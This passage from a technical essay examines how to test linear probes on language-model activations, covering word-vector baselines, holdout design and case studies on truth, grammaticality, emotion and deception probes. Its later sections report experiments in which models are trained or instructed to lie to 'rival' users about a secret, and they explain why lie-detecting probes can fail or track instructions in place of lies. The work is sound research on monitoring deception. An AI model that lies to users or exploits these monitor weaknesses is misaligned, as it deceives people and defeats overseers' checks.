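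R² barely reflects how well a probe locates places within countries, because only about 4% of the variance in latitude lies within countries. A within-country correlation of 0.35 can therefore account for at most $0.35^2\times0.04$, or half a percentage point, of the total variance. Llama-2-7B's within-country correlation is much higher than GloVe's (0.35 against 0.06). Llama-2-7B also reaches between 55% and 75% of the correlation expected from its R², compared with 40% to 60% for Pythia and about a third for GloVe. The transformers carry more information than GloVe about where places lie within countries, as well as identifying countries more often.

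Entity vectors also contain some of this information. For the places that have them, their within-country correlations are 0.25 and 0.11, about the same as Pythia's (0.21 and 0.13) and lower than Llama-2-7B's (0.36 and 0.24).

For death years, within-century correlations are at most 0.14 for every representation. As explained earlier, these correlations would be low even for a probe that read a continuous timeline, so we can't use them to compare the representations.

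### Subtracting word vectors and country labels

Probes on two representations can score similarly while using different information. To find out how much of the geographic information a probe can decode from Llama-2 is also in word vectors, Barenholtz fitted a linear map from each name's averaged word vector to its Llama-2 activation. He subtracted the part of the activation that this map predicted and trained a new probe on the remainder. The subtraction removed a third or less of the activations' variance, but R² for places fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the set of word vectors and the coordinate. For death years, it fell from 0.78 to about 0.3.

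Any large deletion might damage a probe, so he ran two comparisons. In one he removed random directions that held the same share of the variance. In the other he repeated the subtraction after assigning the word vectors to the wrong names. R² barely changed in either case.

The comparison with wrong names is a weak test. Across roughly 27,000 training names, 300 irrelevant inputs can account for only about 1% of the variance, so almost nothing is subtracted. The comparison confirms only that the procedure itself does no harm. Removing random directions confirms that losing this much variance does not necessarily hurt the probe. This is also a mild test, because it removes only a little of each feature, and a linear probe can usually still read what is left.

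Word vectors and activations both contain information about which country a place is in, and that might be all they share. Barenholtz's subtraction of country labels, described earlier, removes this shared information. It cut R² to almost zero but improved the order within countries, where a new probe's correlations were 0.55 and 0.53, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the original probe.

The reason lies in what the probe minimises. Its total squared error splits exactly into two parts:

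$$\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2=\sum_c n_c\,(\bar y_c-\bar{\hat y}_c)^2+\sum_i\Bigl[(y_i-\bar y_{c(i)})-(\hat y_i-\bar{\hat y}_{c(i)})\Bigr]^2$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of places in country $c$, and $\bar y_c$ and $\bar{\hat y}_c$ are the averages of their true and predicted latitudes. The first sum measures how well the probe places whole countries, and the second how well it places towns relative to their country's average. With the original activations, there is about 24 times as much variance to explain in the first sum, so fitting the probe improves the placement of countries even when this adds considerable error within them. After the subtraction, every country has nearly the same average activation, so no choice of weights can reduce the first sum much, and the new probe can only reduce the second.

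The invented world of four countries, with places 2 degrees north or south of their country's mean, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the activations hold two features:

- a country signal, equal to the country's mean latitude plus an error that varies from place to place with a standard deviation of 6 degrees;
- a local feature that records exactly how far north or south of the country's mean the place lies.

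With plenty of training places, least squares gives the country signal a weight of $425/461=0.92$ and the local feature a weight of 1. The probe's R² is 0.92. Within a country, though, its predictions combine a true difference of 2 degrees with an error of $0.92\times6=5.5$ degrees, so the within-country correlation is only

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2^2+5.5^2}}=0.34$$

Subtracting the country averages removes everything from the country signal except its error. A new probe gives that signal no weight and uses only the local feature. R² drops to $4/429=0.01$, and the within-country correlation rises to 1.

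These figures resemble those for Llama-2-7B, apart from the perfect correlation at the end. In the example, the original probe gives the local feature its full weight, but noise from the country signal obscures it. A real probe may also give faint local features too little weight, because the ridge penalty discourages the large weights they need. In either case, the activations hold more local information than the original probe's predictions show.

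Since the split was random, tags for states or provinces could supply that information. Subtracting state and province labels as well would test this. If a new probe could still order places within a province, the activations would have to contain more detailed location information than province tags.

After removing country labels from the activations, Barenholtz also subtracted whatever the word vectors could still predict. He compared the effect with that of removing random directions of equal variance. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B.

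| Removed from the activations | R², latitude / longitude | Within-country correlation | R², death year | Within-century correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Country or century labels | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Labels and word vectors | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.46 / 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Labels and random directions | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

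Removing the word vectors lowers the within-country correlations by about 15% for latitude and 25% for longitude relative to the random directions, so word vectors share some of the local order. Resampling whole countries gave intervals for both differences that excluded zero. Most of the local order in places remains after the removal, and a linear map from averaged word vectors cannot account for that part, but the weak order within centuries almost disappears.

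Subtracting the entity vectors would be a more demanding test, because they order places within countries much better than averaged word vectors do. Any local order that remained would be harder to attribute to fixed associations.

A tester can also give the probe the baseline's inputs along with the representation, instead of subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) argue that comparing two separate scores does not show what a representation holds beyond the baseline. They propose measuring how much the representation adds when the probe also has the baseline's information. In their case study, they found that information about parts of speech was accessible in deeper layers than earlier comparisons had suggested.

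Barenholtz's figures allow a rough version of this comparison for places. A linear probe on GloVe vectors alone has an R² of 0.47 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, and one on GloVe combined with Llama-2-7B's activations has 0.88 for both. Adding the activations to the word vectors raises R² by 0.41 for latitude and 0.35 for longitude, while adding the word vectors to the activations raises it by at most 0.01. Almost all the location information that a linear probe can extract from the word vectors is therefore also in the activations, which contain a good deal more.

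### Objections to the baseline

The entity vectors have an unfair advantage over the transformers because they start from the correct Wikipedia article, whereas Llama-2 has to identify the place or person from the name alone. If the two score equally, the transformer has also done this extra step. Barenholtz accepts this and offers the entity vectors as an existence proof that fixed associations can support most of the probe's R² once the referent is known. This undercuts any argument that a high R² requires a world model.

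A more awkward problem is that both the entity vectors and the place names come from Wikipedia. Gurnee and Tegmark kept only places whose articles had at least 5,000 page views over three years. An article about a French village will usually link to its department and region, and those links are used to train the entity vectors. The vectors may therefore contain something close to Wikipedia's own country and province labels, as well as information about which words appear near a name in ordinary prose. Training the entity vectors on text without the link structure, or on a different corpus, would show how much this matters.

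Every representation also scores higher on places that have an entity vector. Llama-2-7B's R² is about 0.9 on those places and 0.7 on the rest. The R² for word embeddings drops by a similar amount, so this hardly affects the comparison between representations, but the scores in the first table are too high for the dataset as a whole.

Static embeddings can also be too weak a baseline. They give "sharp" the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit", and averaging them discards word order. A transformer could beat them by using the same kind of association with more text and more context. So neither the transformer's lead over GloVe nor GloVe's respectable score establishes whether the transformer has a map.

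Barenholtz says his results do not show that language models lack internal models of the world. Word vectors may also contain a map. Karkada and colleagues compared the main directions of variation among 48 American states in word vectors, text-embedding models and a language model, and found similar gradual changes across the map in all of them. If co-occurrence statistics give both word vectors and language models' representations a geographic layout, we would expect probes to score equally well on both.

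The transformers in these comparisons are small and old, and better ones would probably widen the gap. R² would be a poor measure of it, because Llama-2-70B already scores close to what country labels alone can reach, which leaves little room for improvement. Median error and within-country correlation leave much more room, so they would be better scores for comparing the baseline with a current model.

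Barenholtz also recommends test items whose true location or date conflicts with the words around them, such as Moscow in Idaho. Averaging the word vectors for "Idaho's Moscow" would pull the prediction towards Russia, so a probe that places the town in the American Northwest must be reading activations that combine the words in a more useful way. However, a label for Idaho would be enough for the probe to place the town there, so the tester would still have to withhold Idaho from the probe's training.

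## Withholding datasets, topics and formats when the property is a category

Many probes predict a category instead of a number, such as whether a statement is true, whether a sentence is grammatical, or whether a model is lying. Testers of these probes withhold a topic, a dataset or a type of prompt, since they have no country or century to withhold. A holdout tests only for cues that change between training and test, so it is easy to withhold the wrong thing. If every lie in the data follows the same instruction, a probe that only detects the instruction will score perfectly on any withheld topic.

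### Four statements about Lyon

Neuroscientists use a similar test called cross-condition generalisation. Bernardi and colleagues described it in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex* (2020), a study of recordings from monkeys' brains. They trained a linear decoder to tell two categories apart in some experimental conditions, tested it in conditions left out of training, and averaged the scores over the possible choices of training conditions.

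The smallest example has two categories and two conditions. Suppose an activation holds three features of a statement about Lyon:

- whether the statement is true, with strength $a$;
- whether it names the right country, with strength $b$;
- whether it lacks the word "not", with strength $c$.

| Statement | Label | Truth | Right country | No "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon is in France | true | $+a$ | $+b$ | $+c$ |
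| Lyon is in Spain | false | $-a$ | $-b$ | $+c$ |
| Lyon is not in Spain | true | $+a$ | $-b$ | $-c$ |
| Lyon is not in France | false | $-a$ | $+b$ | $-c$ |

When a probe trains on all four kinds of statement, the country feature and the "not" feature don't help, because each is positive for one kind of true statement and negative for the other. The probe relies on the truth feature and classifies every statement correctly, however small $a$ is. A random split would therefore give 100% accuracy.

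Now withhold the two statements that contain "not". The remaining two differ by $(2a, 2b, 0)$, and a linear probe takes its weights from that difference. Its score for "Lyon is not in Spain" is

$$2a\cdot a+2b\cdot(-b)=2(a^2-b^2)$$

and its score for "Lyon is not in France" is the negative of this. The probe labels a statement true if the score is above zero, so it gets both statements right if $a$ is larger than $b$ and both wrong if $b$ is larger. Training on the statements with "not" and testing on the others gives the same result.

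Withholding a country works the same way. A probe trained only on the two statements about France can use the word "not" to tell them apart, so its success on Spain depends on whether $a$ is larger than $c$.

| Strengths $(a, b, c)$ | Random split | "Not" changes | Country changes | Average of holdouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| (1, 2, 0.5) | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
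| (1, 0.5, 2) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| (1, 1, 1) | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| (1, 2, 2) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the strengths are equal, the four statements are all the same distance apart, like the unrelated country tags discussed earlier, and the probe does no better than chance. But an average of 50% can also come from a probe that is always right in one holdout and always wrong in another. Reporting the result for each holdout separately would distinguish these cases.

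A different holdout could miss the problem. Suppose all the statements are affirmative, and the tester trains a probe on statements about Lyon and tests it on statements about Madrid. A probe that detects only whether a statement names the right country will score 100%, because the statements that do so are the true ones for both cities.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

In leave-one-dataset-out testing, each dataset takes a turn as the withheld block. If $f_{-i}$ is the probe trained on every dataset except $D_i$, then

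$$\text{score}_i=\text{Metric}\,(f_{-i},\,D_i)$$

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied this test to probes that separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. The benchmark combines 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. Two of the datasets share the same system prompts, so Fomin merged them for this test. Of the 17 datasets that remained, six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. Under ordinary cross-validation, a probe could label prompts from those eleven correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from.

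The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 with whole datasets withheld, so the chance of ranking a pair wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Some of the withheld datasets contain only one class, and AUROC requires both, so Fomin pooled the predictions for all of them. Pooling compares scores from different probes, so some of the gap may arise because some probes give generally higher scores than others. But accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both classes, so neither pooling nor the single-class datasets can account for the whole gap.

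The withheld block can be a type of scenario rather than a published dataset. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) probed for judgments such as whether a character in a story acted intentionally or could have foreseen the harm. They built some of their stories from 11 templates covering eight types of scenario and withheld one type at a time, so a probe could not benefit from events or phrasing from its training stories. They also trained separate probes for Chinese and English, because otherwise the translation of a test story could have been in the training set. They split the stories adapted from Reddit posts at random, so scores on the two sets of stories do not measure the same thing.

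### Language proficiency

Probes for how well someone writes in a foreign language have done particularly badly when tested on whole datasets withheld from training. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, collected 6,049 learner texts from nine corpora in seven languages. Each text has a level on the Common European Framework, which runs from A1 for beginners to C2. They merged the top two levels and trained five kinds of probe on seven embedding models, which turn a text into a vector.

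Because the levels are ordered, they scored the probes by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises an error by the square of its size:

$$\kappa=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of texts at level $i$ that the probe places at level $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if predictions were unrelated to levels. The score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for unrelated ones.

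| Predictor | Random split | Corpus withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on activations (average) | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Text length, sentence length and word length | 0.446 | 0.336 |
| Probes' lead | 0.141 | 0.043 |

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan report a drop of 37.9%, but the drop calculated from their averages is 35%. It is more informative that the probes' lead over the three surface measures shrinks by about 70%, so most of what the activations added seems to have been specific to the training corpora.

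The drop in kappa may exaggerate the failure. As with R², the same errors lower kappa more when the test items cover a narrow range. Suppose a probe puts one text in five a single level too high or too low, gets the rest right, and predicts each level about as often as it occurs. Its kappa is 0.95 if the texts are spread evenly over five levels, but only 0.6 if they are split evenly between two neighbouring levels. In the Italian corpus, 96% of the texts are at A2 or B1. If the random-split scores come from a test set that mixes all nine corpora, as the description of the experiment suggests, the two columns are not fully comparable.

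It is also hard to tell which cue the probes relied on, because a new corpus can change the language, the essay topics and the way levels are assigned at the same time. In one corpus, the levels come from the course the student attended, in another from the average of three raters' scores, and in a third from judges who compared essays in pairs. Even a perfect measure of proficiency would not match some of these labels.

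Withholding other corpora changes less. There are two corpora in English and two in Portuguese, so when one is withheld, the probe has still trained on its language. The Czech, German and Italian texts come from a single project. One of the better probes scored lowest at the final layer on Arabic and Estonian, for which the training data has no other corpus in the same language or from the same project. These are also the only two languages outside the Indo-European family, which Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan suggest as the explanation. Withholding one language at a time, and separately one essay topic at a time, would help distinguish these possibilities.

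### Grammaticality

Probes for grammaticality carry over to new material much better. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) tested 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Several of their experiments use BLiMP, a benchmark of English sentence pairs such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". It has 67 datasets, each covering one kind of contrast.

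They used a mass-mean probe, which is even simpler than ridge regression. Its direction is the average activation of the grammatical sentences minus that of the ungrammatical ones. After centring the activations, the probe labels a sentence grammatical if its activation has a positive dot product with that direction.

Li and Kim trained a probe on each of 40 datasets and tested it on all 40. They counted a probe as successful if it reliably beat probes trained on shuffled labels by at least five points. Excluding cases where the training and test datasets concerned the same grammatical phenomenon lowered the share of successful probes by an average of 2.2% at the end of the sentence and 4.1% at the word where the error becomes apparent.

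These small drops understate how much worse probes do on a new phenomenon. Most of the 1,600 combinations already cross from one phenomenon to another, so removing the rest cannot change the average much. If a tenth of the combinations shared a phenomenon, the two groups' success rates would differ by ten times each drop, or about 22% and 41%. Accuracy was also higher when probes were trained and tested on the same phenomenon, by 6.6% at the end of the sentence and 14% at the critical word. Even so, probes often succeeded on phenomena they had not been trained on, which a separate cue for each kind of error would not explain.

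Even when a phenomenon is held out, the training and test sentences both come from BLiMP and may share a style. Li and Kim therefore also trained probes on example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, and tested them on BLiMP. These probes succeeded on 94% of the datasets for the largest Qwen3 model and 13% for the smallest Pythia model.

Probability is a more serious rival cue, because language models usually assign a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to its ungrammatical partner, whatever the phenomenon. Li and Kim reversed this cue instead of withholding it. They trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, then tested them on ordinary sentences. A probe that relied on probability should have done no better than chance, and probably worse, but accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points for any model. This is much better evidence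 that the probes don't rely on probability than success on any number of new phenomena would be.

They also trained probes on plausible sentences and tested them on implausible ones, which lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on average. When probes trained on English sentences were tested on five other languages, they lost little accuracy in Llama models but a lot in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B.

In the five models with the strongest results, the English probes counted as successful averaged 67% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The direction they learned generalizes widely, but it separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences only moderately well.

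### Deception probes that always see the same prompt

A perfect score on new topics can mean very little. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained probes to detect when Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, was lying. The data cover 12 facts each from geography, science and history. A probe trained on any one of these domains had an AUROC of 1.000 on each of the other two.

But all the lies came from prompts that began by inviting the model to play a fiction game, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. A probe that detected only the fiction game would also have scored 1.000 in every domain, as Nyoma acknowledges. Probes trained on geography and tested on science had an AUROC of at least 0.965 at every layer. This would be expected if the cue were easy to find in the wording, but it doesn't prove that the probes used the wording.

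Nyoma then changed the prompt as well. Some lies came from the fiction game and others from a bluffing game, in which the model had to make the user believe something false. A probe trained on one kind of lie and tested on the other had a mean AUROC of 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 across families. To compare models with different activations, these probes used each activation's similarity to 48 reference prompts, so the difference from 1.000 does not isolate the effect of the new format.

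Transfer between the two games is much better evidence than transfer between school subjects, but both games ask the model to say something false, so the probe may detect the request rather than the lie. Prompt length also remains a problem for some models. When filler made the honest prompts as long as the lying ones, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 was still 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. Nyoma could not establish whether the difference in length had helped the earlier probe or the filler itself had disrupted Phi-3.

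Other deception probes face the same difficulty with instructions. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, notes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions, and reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on new cases of strategic deception. Such a probe learns from the label "the instruction was deceptive", which need not match "the model lied". If the model lies at rate $d_h$ under honest instructions and $d_d$ under deceptive ones, and each instruction supplies half the examples, the two labels agree at a rate of

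$$\tfrac12\bigl[(1-d_h)+d_d\bigr]$$

If a model is told to be honest in half the cases and deceptive in the other half, and it lies in 10% of the honest cases and 80% of the deceptive ones, then labeling by instruction and labeling by actual lies give the same label in 85% of cases. If the model always follows the instruction, the two labels always agree, and the training data can't show whether a probe detects lies or instructions.

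Jayabahu also inserted responses that stated no fact relevant to the question, so none could be a lie. Probes could still detect whether an honest or a deceptive instruction had come before these responses.

### Emotion and pain

Writers of test material often try to remove the most obvious cue. Barenholtz reports that Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found directions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that predict which emotion a character in a story is feeling. The instructions for writing the stories banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms.

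The ban removes the word "desperate" but not the vocabulary that goes with desperation. In one of the original stories, a man has lost his job, his wife has left him, and he faces arrest. To test how well such vocabulary alone distinguishes the emotions, Barenholtz averaged static word embeddings over each story. The original stories were not public, so he used 709 stories about 12 emotions from an independent replication that followed the same writing instructions.

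He withheld a quarter of the topics. On stories about those topics, the averaged word vectors separated each emotion from the other eleven with a mean AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, depending on the embedding. They classified 41% to 51% of the stories correctly among the twelve emotions, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common emotion. Directions built only from the embeddings of the emotions' names had a mean AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80.

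These results show that withholding topics and banning the emotion word, even together, cannot rule out that Claude's directions depend on vocabulary alone. They do not show that the directions do depend on it alone, since nobody has scored Claude on the same stories. Sofroniew and colleagues also used scenarios in which one quantity changes while the wording stays nearly the same. These scenarios provide better evidence about the model because they remove most of the vocabulary cue.

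Pain is a similar case. Tagliabue and colleagues (2026) looked for a pain direction in 25 open-weight models, using sentences such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:". Half of their main set describes some kind of pain, and the other half describes fear, neutral situations and other controls. Barenholtz withheld sets of sentences, not whole topics. Averaged word vectors separated pain from the controls with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.73 for a keyword baseline and 0.91 to 1.00 for the language models. This comparison favors the language models, because their figures come from the best of many layers.

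The word vectors' AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.71 when the pain sentences had to be separated from a new kind of control, descriptions of intense positive experiences. Tagliabue and colleagues report that the directions separated the two in every language model. Both kinds of sentence describe strong feeling, so the directions' success is harder to explain by a cue for emotional intensity.

### Truth and negation

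Early work on truth probes first varied the topic between training and test data, and later the form of the statement. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark collected simple true and false statements on separate subjects, such as the locations of cities and the meanings of Spanish words. Probes trained on one subject often worked on others, and Marks and Tegmark took this as evidence that language models represent truth linearly.

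In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann found that existing truth probes, trained on affirmative statements, often failed on negated ones. A probe that detects only whether Lyon is associated with France would classify "Lyon is in France" correctly but "Lyon is not in France" incorrectly.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained much of this failure in 2024. As Jayabahu recounts, they found that a direction learned from affirmative statements mixes a general truth direction with a second direction whose relation to truth reverses when a statement is negated. Training on both affirmative and negated statements separates the two. In the example about Lyon, they correspond to the features with strengths $a$ and $b$.

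### Two labels that always agree in training

Jayabahu's main experiment reproduces this problem in a setting where the model has a reason to lie. The system prompt contains a secret value, 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should give an ally the correct value and a rival the other one.

| User | Secret value | Answer the model should give |
|---|---|---|
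| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a tester trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is honest. The labels for the secret value are then identical to the labels for the prescribed answer, so training a probe to predict one is the same calculation as training it to predict the other. More ally conversations would not separate the two. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

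With rivals, the two labels are opposites. Since swapping the labels turns every correctly ranked pair into an incorrectly ranked one, the same probe's scores must satisfy

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}}=1-\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

A truth score close to 0 therefore means that the probe predicts the prescribed answer almost perfectly. Reversing the probe's output would recover the truth, so the low score does not show that the model has hidden or lost it.

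The table gives results at the final layer for conversations with rivals. In most rows, the model had been trained with reinforcement learning to play the game well. Each prompt assigned two new letters to the values 0 and 1, and the model answered with one of them, to keep a probe from succeeding by predicting the next character.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Truth AUROC, trained on allies | Truth AUROC, trained on both |
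|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B (three training runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, larger training steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to lie instead of rewarded | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original training settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The arithmetic of the Lyon example explains this pattern. If the activation holds the secret value with strength $a$ and the prescribed answer with strength $b$, a probe trained on allies gives the wrong result for rivals whenever $b$ is larger than $a$. That is plausibly the case at the final layer, where the model is about to produce its answer. At some earlier layers, ally-trained probes on several of the models that lied scored 1.000, as they would if $a$ were larger than $b$ there.

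The Llama model with the original settings and the Mistral model had not learned the game. They gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret was, so they were wrong about half the time. Those answers carried no information about the secret, which may be why the probes trained on allies did not reverse. In the runs where the model always gave the prescribed answer, the data cannot show whether a probe tracks that answer or the model's own.

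Training on conversations with both allies and rivals solves the labelling problem. A linear probe cannot recover the secret from the prescribed answer and the user's role alone, because the answer matches the secret for allies and contradicts it for rivals. A probe that succeeds on both must use something else in the activations. However, the probes trained on both had about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu did not repeat the test with equal numbers, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of mixing the two kinds of conversation.

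A score of 1.000 also doesn't show that the model has a belief about the secret, because the prompt states the value and the probe could be reading a retained copy of it. Jayabahu tested this with a version in which the model had to work out the value, for example by comparing the lengths of two queues. In a Gemma model instructed to lie, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 at a later layer, whereas a stated value was readable by layer 4. This delay is evidence against simple copying. Probes trained on two of the four question templates also recovered the value on the other two, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 onwards, although all four templates required the same kind of comparison. This Gemma model lied to rivals only some of the time, and all of Jayabahu's attempts to use reward to train a model to lie about an inferred value failed.

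Testers who compare several models or prompts often train a new probe for each one, which complicates the comparison. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions about how to treat rivals. Truth probes retrained for each wording on conversations with allies had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on conversations with rivals, as if some wordings had erased or reversed the model's truth signal. A single probe trained under a separate reference wording scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. For one wording, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986 on the same conversations, although both had been perfect on new conversations with allies. Much of the apparent effect of wording therefore came from retraining the probe.

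A fixed probe is not always the better choice. When Jayabahu applied probes trained on stated values to the task with inferred values, AUROC fell as low as 0.282 in one model, while retrained probes reached 1.000.

Training a truth probe on both kinds of conversation also requires examples in which the model is known to be lying. Someone who wants to use the probe to catch a deceptive model may not have any, because nobody has caught the model lying yet.
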